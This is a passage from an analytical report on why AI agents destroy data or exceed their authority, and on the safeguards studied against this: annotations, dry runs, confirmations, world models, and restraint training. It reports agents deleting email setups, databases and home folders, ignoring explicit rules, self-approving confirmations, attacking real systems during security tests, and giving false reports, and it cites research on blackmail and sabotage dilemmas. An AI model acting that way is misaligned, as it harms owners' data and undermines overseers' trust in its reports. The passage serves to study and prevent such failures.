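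The researchers measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they broke anything along the way, so this is weak evidence about warnings. It does suggest leaving out what the agent can easily find for itself. For Ash, a useful file might have had three lines:

- The messages are on Proton's server. The mail program on this machine only gives access to them.
- Wendler relies on this mail program. Only he can approve removing it.
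- Everyone on the Discord server can read the public channels.

These lines would correct false beliefs about where the messages are, who depends on the mail program, who can give permission and who can read a message. Nobody has tested whether they would have changed Ash's behavior. Such a file can go out of date, and a persuasive stranger could get the agent to change it. The owner can prevent such changes by making the file read-only for the agent, but the agent can still ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored the rule against making changes.

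### Why an annotation is only a hint

MCP servers can also attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a server leaves them out, applications should assume that the tool may make destructive changes, that repeating a call may have further effects, and that the tool may reach outside systems.

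An annotation is only a hint because nothing checks it against the tool's code. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), points out that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. It advises applications not to trust annotations from untrusted servers, and to rely on network controls or sandboxes when they need a guarantee.

A truthful annotation can still lack the detail an agent needs, because it describes the tool in general and not a particular call. The PocketOS agent needed to know whose data was on the volume. A "destructive" label on Railway's deletion tool would have indicated only that deleting a volume destroys data, which the agent surely knew already.

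Many tools have no annotations. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools in July 2026. They found that 74% of the tools had at least one annotation, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of all the tools. Among tools from other publishers, 47.2% had no annotations.

Annotations are mainly useful to the application, which can ask the user before running a tool labelled destructive. Model Context Protocol describes this as the most common use. However, in *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 41 open-source applications and developer kits and found that the "destructive" label made no difference in 39 of them, which either asked regardless of the label or never asked.

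### Looking before acting

The most direct way to correct a false belief is a read-only query whose answer depends on the fact in question.

| Possible false belief | What the agent can check |
|---|---|
| The new folder exists | The contents of the folder above it |
| This is a test database | The database's name, address and newest records |
| This key only reaches staging | The projects and operations the provider allows for it |
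| Nothing else uses this volume | The services attached to it |
| There is a separate backup | Where the backup is and whether it survives deletion of the original |

A harness can run some simple checks without the model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a checker for shell commands that tests whether the grammar is valid, the program exists and its options are real. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from checking options, and the other two checks caught half of the errors.

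Althoubi's checker can't detect when a valid command is a bad idea. A correctly written command to delete the wrong database would pass. The rename loop that left one photo out of 883 ran without a syntax error, so it probably would have passed too if the harness had checked the grammar with the Mac's own shell.

The environment can also change between the check and the action. Althoubi tested this with edits to program files. When an edit specified line numbers and the file had meanwhile shifted by one line, the edit silently damaged the file 99.1% of the time. When the edit quoted the exact text to replace, it either worked or failed with an error. Databases could be protected in the same way. For example, a command to delete a volume only if its label is still "staging" would fail safely if the agent had the wrong volume.

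Agents also overlook information they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted solutions to tasks in the agents' environments. In one test, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, so the result probably overstates how often agents miss a useful fact. Still, an agent that sees a "production" label won't necessarily act on it.

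### Dry runs

A dry run corrects false beliefs about what a command will do. Terraform's `plan` command compares the written description of the infrastructure with the state file and with the current condition of the resources that the file records. It then lists everything Terraform would create, change or delete.

The list depends on the state file. Grigorev's first plan did not show that the state file was missing, but it did show a hundred or so new resources, which were a strong clue that something was wrong. After the agent had restored the old state file, a preview of `terraform destroy` would have listed the course platform's database. Terraform had the wrong file for the job, but the preview would have accurately shown what the command was about to delete. It would not have listed the database's automatic backups as separate deletions, though AWS deleted those too.

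Previews also exist outside programming. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, and the flight is nonrefundable. Asking for both prices first would have prevented this, as would a temporary hold that expires unless the agent confirms it.

Some actions can't be previewed. An agent negotiating a price can't find out how the other side will react without making the offer. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes a related limit for whole plans, which can't be checked in advance when an agent chooses one step at a time, as most tool-using agents do.

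An agent can also be wrong about whether a command is a preview, as may have happened with Prisma's `migrate diff`.

### Rehearsal in a copy

When a tool has no dry run, the agent can run the real command on a copy and see what changes. This can reveal undocumented side effects. Kovalenko and Redchych used this approach on their 128 functions. They ran each one in a simulator and compared the complete state before and after, including parts that the function's output doesn't show. They found that 49 of the functions change the state.

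Comparing states doesn't settle which changes are harmful. Kovalenko and Redchych had two people and two language models label the functions, and the labelers disagreed about some of them. For example, the models counted overwriting a file as destructive, but the people didn't.

Rehearsing a command on a copy also shows only how it affects what was copied. If someone had cloned Ash's virtual machine and run the reset there, they would have seen the mail program disappear. They wouldn't have learned that the email would survive, because the clone wouldn't have included Proton's server. If the clone had stayed connected to Proton, a different command might have deleted the real messages during the rehearsal. The cybersecurity tests went wrong in a similar way, because a supposedly closed exercise had internet access.

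A language model can also simulate the tools by generating plausible results. This is safe and takes few resources, but a model that wrongly treats a reset as deleting the server copy will probably simulate that deletion. Another approach is to train a separate model to predict consequences.

### Checking the result

Checking afterwards corrects a false belief that an action succeeded. The check has to use a source other than the original success message, such as the provider's website in the email case.

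Sometimes the agent gets no answer, perhaps because the connection dropped while it was paying an invoice. Trofimov and Novikov point out that every obvious response is risky. If the agent pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the invoice may stay unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. The agent needs a way to look up the payment's status, or a payment service that recognizes a repeated request and processes it only once. MCP's annotations can't specify that a tool offers a status lookup.

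A check should also look for unwanted changes, because a check of the goal alone would miss them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also changed something without authorization.

Checking can't undo an irreversible action, but it can keep the damage from growing. For example, it can correct a false report that lost data can't be recovered, like the one the Replit agent gave.

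### When is it worth looking?

Every check takes time, so an agent can't check everything. The value of information is decision theorists' term for the benefit of learning something before making a choice. Zhang cites the classic result that information obtained without time or effort can't make a single decision-maker worse off, because they can always ignore it. When a check does take time or effort, it is worthwhile only if the answer might change the decision enough to justify it.

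Suppose an agent wants to delete a storage volume to finish a task. All the numbers here are invented:

- Finishing the task is worth *w* = $100.
- There is a *q* = 5% chance that production also uses the volume.
- If it does, deleting it costs *D* = $10,000.
- Looking up which services use the volume costs *c* = $1.
- Asking the owner costs $20 of the owner's time.

If the lookup and the owner both give the right answer, and the agent stops when the volume is shared, the expected values are:

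| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | $100 − 0.05 × $10,000 | −$400 |
| Stop | No gain or loss | $0 |
| Look, then decide | 0.95 × $100 − $1 | $94 |
| Ask, then decide | 0.95 × $100 − $20 | $75 |

Looking is best by a wide margin. In general, it beats going ahead when:

*q* × (*D* − *w*) > *c*

Here the left side is $495, compared with a cost of $1.

Going ahead is best when a mistake is very unlikely or would do little damage. If the agent created the volume itself a minute ago, *q* might be only 0.001%. The left side is then about 10 cents, so even a $1 lookup isn't worth it.

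Asking is best when the agent can't find a reliable answer on its own. Suppose the lookup misses one in five shared volumes because the agent's credentials don't cover every project. If the lookup finds nothing, the chance that the volume is shared is still:

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 1.04%

The expected loss is about $104, slightly more than the task is worth, so the agent should stop even if the lookup result is reassuring. Asking the owner is now the best choice.

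In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to whether an agent should ask the user a question, weighing the expected benefit of an answer against the user's effort in giving it. Agents often act when they should ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* included ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails matched. Models were told to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of runs they made a change without asking first. The rate ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, though newer models have since replaced both.

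Goal fixation can distort each part of this calculation. An agent that treats the $100 task as if it were worth $10,000 sees no benefit in looking, because *D* − *w* is zero. An agent that convinces itself that *q* is 0.005% calculates a benefit of about 50 cents and skips the lookup to save a dollar. An agent may also look, find that production uses the volume, explain this away and delete the volume anyway. The lookup has no value for that agent, because no answer would change what it does.

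Letting a possibly fixated agent decide whether to run the lookup is therefore risky. The harness can run it before every deletion and block the command if the volume belongs to production. This wastes a dollar on some harmless deletions, but it doesn't depend on the agent's estimates.

### Reversible actions and backups

Reversible actions and backups still help when the agent is wrong about its environment, because they reduce the damage. If a backup in the volume example cut the loss from $10,000 to $400, going ahead would be worth $80, which is better than interrupting the owner but worse than spending $1 to look. Moving files to a trash folder, or disabling an account for a week before deleting it, also limits the damage.

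The agent or its owner can also be wrong about whether an action is reversible, as Grigorev was about the backups that AWS deleted with the database. The best evidence that a backup works is that somebody has recently restored data from it.

Undoing an action doesn't undo people's reactions to it. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. Similarly, an agent that sends a message by mistake can delete its own copy, but the recipient will still have read it.

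### Asking for confirmation

Confirmation requests bring in a person who may know something the agent doesn't, but many systems don't make them. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive MCP tools have no confirmation step of their own, and 32 of the 41 applications and developer kits they studied don't ask by default. Tool and application developers often leave confirmation to each other. The developers of one mapping tool, for example, turned off its confirmation because they expected applications to ask.

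Some tools require the model to set an input such as "confirm=true", but the model can do this without a person's approval. In a test by Yao and colleagues with a harmless task, models in five different setups filled in the confirmation themselves and deleted a note. A safer default is to refuse when nobody is available to approve, as Codex's command-line program did when it ran without a user present.

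Yao and colleagues calculate that if applications asked before every tool call not labeled safe, the share of destructive combinations of tool and application that run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But applications would also ask about 82.6% of the tools that looked destructive and turned out not to be, up from 32.5%. People who have approved hundreds of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them. A user who reads only one request in ten will catch at most about a tenth of the mistakes that a careful reader would.

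People also approve bad actions after some thought, as Grigorev did with `terraform destroy` because he didn't know the state file had been swapped. If an agent wrongly believes that a volume is unused, a request such as "Delete the unused staging volume?" can give the person approving it the same mistaken belief. The harness could instead write the request using facts it has looked up, such as "Delete volume 4, used by production and last written to two minutes ago?"

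### The email reset with these methods

The table applies each method to Ash's reset. These are judgments about a single case, and nobody has rerun it.

| Method | Would it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|
| Documentation of the reset | Probably, if it stated that messages stay on the server |
| "Destructive" annotation | No, Ash already called the reset "nuclear" |
| Record of who depends on the mail program | Possibly, by pointing Ash to Wendler |
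| Looking at where messages are stored | Probably, if Ash had connected this with the reset |
| Dry run | Possibly, by listing only local files |
| Rehearsal in a copy | Possibly, by showing the loss of the mail program |
| Checking the result | Not the reset, but it could have prevented the false report |
| Backup of the mail setup | Not the reset, but Wendler could have restored email quickly |
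| Confirmation from Shapira | No, Ash asked and Shapira approved |
| Confirmation from Wendler | Very probably |

Clear documentation would have removed secrecy as a reason for the reset, but Ash might still have run it to satisfy Shapira. The confirmation request would have worked in either case if it had gone to Wendler's verified account and the harness had blocked the reset until he answered. Wendler knew how long the mail program had taken to install and could see the mailbox on Proton's website, so he had little reason to approve the reset.

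## Training agents to predict consequences and hold back

Many actions can't be tested in a dry run, so some researchers train world models, which take the current state or observation and an action, and predict what comes next. A world model can be separate from the agent or part of it, and it supplies *T̂*, the estimate of what each action changes. Better predictions can correct an agent's mistaken beliefs, but they don't change how much weight it gives to damage it has correctly predicted. To change that weight, developers train agents to hold back.

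### What a world model predicts

World models for agents that operate screens differ in how much of the next screen they predict. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes several kinds:

- a short description in words of what will change
- a textual sketch of the next screen, including where things are
- a full screenshot, produced by an image generator
- HTML code that a browser can turn into the next screen
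- numbers inside the model that represent only what the action changes

The paper favors the last kind because predicting a whole screen takes more computing than is needed to choose an action. A short description also takes little computing, but it may leave out the change that matters.

In a terminal, the next observation is plain text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces two language models that play the part of the environment in seven domains, including terminals, software engineering, websites and desktop systems. If *c* is a description of the setting, the model *f* reads the observations and actions so far and writes the observation it expects next:

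*ô*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ)

In one example, the description specifies a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, and the agent tries to install a large software package. The model should show the download finishing and the installation then failing for lack of space. If the agent later checks how full the disk is, the result should be consistent with that failure.

The Qwen Team trained the models in three stages, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models first learned from records of actions and their results. Next they learned to reason about the result before writing it. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. In this stage, the models earned rewards for predictions that matched the real environment.

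These models learn to predict observations, which is a serious limitation when the damage doesn't show up in the output. If a reset command prints "success", a model that predicts "success" is perfectly accurate even if it has no information about what happens to the owner's email. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), a judge model checks whether a prediction captures the action's effect and ignores differences in wording. But the judge compares the prediction with the next observation, so it can't count an effect missing from that observation. Longer recordings help somewhat, because a later command may reveal the earlier damage.

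The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that tool-using agents need world models because each tool call changes hidden parts of the environment. These parts are also the least likely to appear in recordings.

### Simulating before acting

*Computer-Using World Model* (2026) gives an example of an agent using such a model when its task is to add password protection to an Excel workbook.

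1. **Propose.** The agent lists a few possible clicks, including "Title" and "Protect Workbook".
2. **Simulate.** The world model predicts the screen that would follow each click, and nothing happens to the real workbook.
3. **Score.** The agent compares the predicted screens with the goal.
4. **Act.** It clicks "Protect Workbook", because that screen comes closest to the goal.

The agent can repeat these steps from the new screen. Some systems turn the scores into weights. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) adapts a rule from robot control that, in its standard form, weights an option with predicted cost *C* in proportion to e^(−*C*). If three options have predicted costs of 1, 2 and 4, the first gets 71% of the weight. But if the world model has overlooked some damage and the first option's true cost is 5, that option should have received only 4%. The paper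 warns that wrong predictions could lead to unsafe actions in real environments and says people would need to oversee such an agent.

In 2023 Hao and colleagues' system RAP used a language model as a world model to plan solutions to reasoning problems. WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), applied the idea to websites by asking a general-purpose language model to imagine the result of each candidate action. It did better on three benchmarks than agents that acted without simulating. The main alternative was tree search, in which an agent takes real actions along one path, then backs up and tries another. WebDreamer was competitive with tree search and four to five times more efficient. It also didn't need to back up, which is often impossible on a real website, for instance after placing an order.

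The WebDreamer researchers then trained a small world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million synthetic examples of web interactions. It performed about as well as GPT-4o, and better after further training on particular sites. *R-WoM* (2025) instead gives the world model relevant tutorials before it simulates an action, to improve its predictions.

Whether simulation prevents damage depends on how the agent scores the predicted outcomes. If the score measures only progress toward the goal, the agent will choose the fastest route even when the world model correctly predicts that this route will destroy a mailbox. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *SafePred* that earlier work on world models focused on task performance and gave little attention to safety.

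### Accuracy on ordinary and rare actions

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models predict the next state exactly. They compared general-purpose models, given three examples in the prompt, with small models they trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The last column is for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Environment | Best general-purpose model | Small trained model |
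|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| Tool calls (StableToolBench) | 0% | 48.9% |

The tool calls are closest to what tool-using agents do, and even the trained model predicted fewer than half of the responses exactly. Exact matching is a harsh standard because it rejects predictions that have the right content in different words. On a measure that gives credit for shared words, the trained model scored 79%. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better.

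Errors add up when an agent plans several steps ahead. If each prediction has a 79% chance of being right and the errors are independent, only about 10% of ten-step simulations will be right throughout. Not every error ruins a plan, though. In the online shop, seven agents completed an average of 30.2% of tasks when they worked in the real shop, and 20.1% when they worked inside the trained world model and their actions were then replayed in the real shop. In the household tasks, the two rates were almost the same.

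A world model can have high average accuracy and still be wrong about every one of the actions that matter most. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's figures, a model that mispredicted all of them could still be 99.2% accurate. Li and colleagues found that the benefits of world models depend on how well the training data covers the agent's behavior. Records of ordinary work contain few database deletions, and probably very few in which the agent deleted the wrong database.

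Simulators could provide more examples. The Qwen Team argues that they are useful where irreversible operations make real practice infeasible, and it simulated about 4,000 OpenClaw environments for training agents. An agent could practice deleting simulated volumes without harming anyone, but if the simulator wrongly treats backups as independent of the volume, the agent will learn the same mistake.

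*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested risk prediction more directly, by giving seven models recorded runs and asking whether an action would break a safety rule. Models with good overall accuracy often had poor recall, meaning they missed many of the risky actions. If 20 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model flags five of those and no others, its accuracy is 98.5% but its recall is only 25%. Several models' recall fell sharply when they had to predict risks beyond the current action.

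### Measuring the harm avoided

Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both measured how safely agents behaved as well as how many tasks they completed.

Chen and colleagues built SafePred, which checks each action that a desktop agent proposes. A language model reads a text version of the screen, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the action's immediate and longer-term effects, then lists any policies the action would violate. If the predicted risk is too high, SafePred blocks the action, explains the problem and has the agent revise its plan.

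Chen and colleagues describe the kind of accident they want to prevent, in which an agent changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses to get a project running. The project now works, but system services that relied on the old version break, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system. The agent overlooked what depended on the old version, much as Ash failed to consider that its owner relied on the mail program.

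On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of runs that complied with the policies from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35%. The agent was GPT-4o, which is now old, and another language model judged compliance.

There is much less evidence about delayed harm than these figures suggest. Judging from the reported percentages, only 44 of the 100 tasks involved long-term risks. The agent violated a policy in three of them without any protection, and in none with SafePred. A general safety prompt also prevented all three violations, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. An agent can avoid violations by doing almost nothing, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

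Zhao and colleagues ran a broader test with newer models. In one condition the agent acted without predictions, in another it could choose to consult a world model, and in the third a gate checked every eligible action and blocked those that looked risky. The table shows their results for digital office-type workflows, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional | Safety, gate | Completion, no predictions | Completion, gate |
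|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer in these workflows, although it used about six times as many tokens. It worked less well in simulated household tasks, where the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

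Giving agents the option to consult the world model made little difference to safety. In the digital workflows, they consulted it in 25 to 47% of runs. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the change improved safety in at most 20% of cases.

The researchers then replaced the predictions to find out whether their content mattered. For this they used Qwen3.5-27B with the gate.

- With irrelevant text in place of the usual feedback, safety was 3.5 points higher than with normal predictions, but completion was 10.5 points lower.
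- With the predictions inverted, safety reached 90.1, but completion collapsed to 13.7.
- With real results, obtained by running each action in a sandbox first, safety was 84.7 and completion 78.3.

In this experiment, the gate worked no better with the true result of each action than with the world model's prediction. Part of the gate's benefit probably comes from interrupting the agent, which reduces all its actions, including harmful ones. To isolate the value of prediction, one could compare the gate with one that blocks the same number of actions at random. Another possible explanation for the sandbox result is that an action can be harmless by itself but contribute to a violation several steps later.

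Checking every action with a language model is slow and expensive. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a neural network small enough to run constantly, which updates a compact estimate of risk as the agent works. However, a risk estimate is less useful to an owner than a prediction such as "this will remove the only mail setup".

### Putting the prediction inside the agent

Developers can also train the agent itself to predict results. Many agents learn by imitating expert demonstrations, which show what an expert did but not what would have happened after a mistake. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) addresses this by having the agent try several other actions at each point in a demonstration and recording what happens. It uses the recordings in two ways.

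In implicit world modeling, the agent first learns to predict the state *s′* that followed each action *a* in state *s*. Training minimizes:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what happened. The same model then learns to imitate the expert, so whatever it learned about consequences can affect its choices. It doesn't need a separate simulator at run time.

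In self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the result of an alternative and writes an explanation *c* of why the expert's choice was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action *a*ₑ:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*c*, *a*ₑ | *s*)

For example, if the expert chose a $15 blue shirt and the agent tried a $30 red one, the explanation for why the blue shirt is better might be that the red one exceeds the user's $20 budget.

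Both methods beat plain imitation for three small models on all eight benchmarks. On WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B scored 41.8% with imitation and 60.2% with implicit world modeling. On a travel-planning benchmark, where plans have to satisfy many constraints, self-reflection raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 17.2% to 32.2%. The advantage persisted after reinforcement learning on the three benchmarks where the researchers tested this.

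The explanations helped because they rested on observed results. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from explanations written without trying the alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Learning from explanations based on observed results raised the score from 47.3% to 58.2%.

Later methods build prediction into reinforcement learning, which normally trains a terminal agent only on whether it completed the job. Each run also contains the output of the agent's commands, such as file listings and error messages. *ECHO* (2026) trains the agent to predict that output as well, which requires no additional runs. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) likewise trains action and prediction together. The Qwen Team found that world-model training as a warm-up also improved an agent's later performance on seven benchmarks.

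Zhang and colleagues' study found gains in completed tasks, which don't show whether the agents caused less damage. The prediction loss also treats all results alike. An agent can learn that one command produces an error message and another permanently erases a folder, but not learn that the second result is worse. To learn that, it needs demonstrations, explanations or rewards that favor leaving the folder alone.

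### What the Richens theorem guarantees

A capable agent may need a world model even if nobody trains it to predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem to this effect under the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and its rules don't change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
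- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- The agent is good at a wide range of goals. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies:

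|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof uses goals that can be met in either of two ways. A maintenance robot, for instance, may have to either fix a machine or find an engineer. If it goes looking for the engineer, its choice gives information about which option is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices make it possible to work out the probabilities.

Suppose an agent handles goals with up to 51 subgoals and does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent, so *n* is 51 and *δ* is 0.2. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the error is at most:

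√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (50 × 0.8) ) ≈ 0.11

The estimate is therefore between 39% and 61%. The agent must have learned something real about its environment and must learn more as its goals get longer.

The guarantee is nearly useless for rare events. If a command has a 0.1% chance of wiping a disk, the same agent's estimate can be off by up to 0.7 percentage points, seven times the true probability. The theorem therefore allows the agent to treat the risk as zero. If the disk holds data worth $1 million, the agent would then be ignoring an expected loss of $1,000. The theorem guarantees an error of at most half the true probability only if the agent can handle goals with about 10,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn improbable transitions.

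The second assumption also excludes irreversible actions. After an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the states in which that file exists are no longer reachable. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply to the environments where destructive actions matter most. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and can't see everything, which makes it more relevant to language models. The extension removes two assumptions but keeps the one about reachability.

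The theorem's guarantee also depends on which goals the agent is good at. Suppose the state consists of two facts, whether a report is finished and whether a colleague's backup exists, and the backup has no effect on the report. An agent can then be perfect at every goal about the report while ignoring the backup, and its choices will contain no information about which actions destroy the backup. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the agent is also good at goals about the backup, but companies mostly train and select agents for finishing reports. A language model will still have learned a lot about backups from its training text, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

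Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an agent's choices contain a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how the agent uses this model. An agent could still fail as Dennett's first robot did, by not using what it knows.

### OpenAI's training against data destruction

OpenAI's *Codex system card*, for the first version of its coding agent, lists accidental data destruction among the mistakes Codex could make without a sandbox, so the sandbox was the protection. By February 2026, OpenAI was also training the model itself to avoid destroying data, as the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes.

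OpenAI found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made during the job. An agent asked to "clean the folder", for example, might run a command that deletes the user's unsaved work along with the clutter. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the agent's, and rewarded the agent for leaving the user's edits in place. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program telling the model to ask the user about such conflicts, and built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions.

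This training targets one situation that often leads to damage. Events in July 2026 suggest that restraint in that situation doesn't guarantee restraint in others. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects reports about a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, the CEO of OthersideAI, said the model had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database when the agent ran "destructive integration tests" on its own initiative. According to Vaughan, every reported deletion happened when the agent had full access and no sandbox.

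OpenAI had anticipated the problem in its June system card for GPT-5.6, which classified unauthorized destructive actions as severity-3 misalignment. The website nocode.tech quotes the card as attributing them to "a mix of overeagerness to complete the task and interpreting user instructions too permissively". Overeagerness is close to goal fixation, and interpreting instructions too permissively is a false belief about permission.

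The website 0dev reports that OpenAI responded by telling Codex not to reuse system environment variables, strengthening the automatic checks on risky deletion commands and adding more reinforcement learning for safety. Environment variables are named settings, and one of them typically holds the location of the user's home folder. If an agent reuses that variable for a temporary folder and wrongly assumes the new value took effect, its cleanup command can delete the real home folder.

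The July reports don't prove that the February training failed, because they don't show how many deletions it prevented and GPT-5.6 may not have had the same training. The reports also come from users with unusually permissive settings, which make any error more damaging.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back more often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's recklessness partly to a lack of training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it is blocked.

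*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about which kinds of training generalize. It uses older Claude models and fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a strong goal and can protect it through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Such behavior is agentic misalignment rather than goal fixation, but in both cases the agent gives a goal more weight than a serious harm.

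The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas very similar to the test, using only responses in which the model behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. The results were much better when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well.

| Training examples | Amount | Misaligned behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
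| The same, with good reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with good reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

In the last set of examples, a user can achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude only gives advice, so the examples are quite unlike the test. Even so, training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The quality of the answers was crucial, and without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%.

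Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment with situations unlike the training examples. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on close copies of the narrower test didn't reduce misalignment on the broader assessment, so a developer who relied on that training could get an excellent test score for a model that still misbehaved in other situations.

Two other methods also generalized. The first was training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, which reduced blackmail in the test from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The second was adding tool definitions to conversation-only safety exercises. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the dilemmas. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety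 exercises were conversations without tools. The researchers think this gap was largely responsible for the misbehavior, which suggests that a model can learn restraint as a chatbot but fail to apply it as an agent.

None of these tests measures whether an agent deletes the wrong files. A model may well learn from the advice examples to give less weight to a task and more to other people's interests, which would help with goal fixation. But the examples contain no facts about a particular environment, so an agent can't learn from them which database it is connected to.

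The break-ins during cybersecurity tests suggest that ethical reasoning also can't restrain an agent that doesn't recognize that anyone could be hurt. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 later attacked a real company. In the dilemmas, the possible victim is usually obvious. But Opus 4.7 believed it had permission, and Mythos 5 explained away the evidence that its targets were real, so neither treated its situation as one in which it might wrong somebody.

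Researchers could fairly easily measure how the advice examples affect ordinary accidents by testing a model trained with them and one trained without them on the desktop tasks from BLIND-ACT and the simulated errors from *Agent Meltdowns*. If the model trained with the examples went beyond its instructions less often after an ordinary "file not found" error, that would be good evidence that the effect of the training carries over from blackmail to everyday work.
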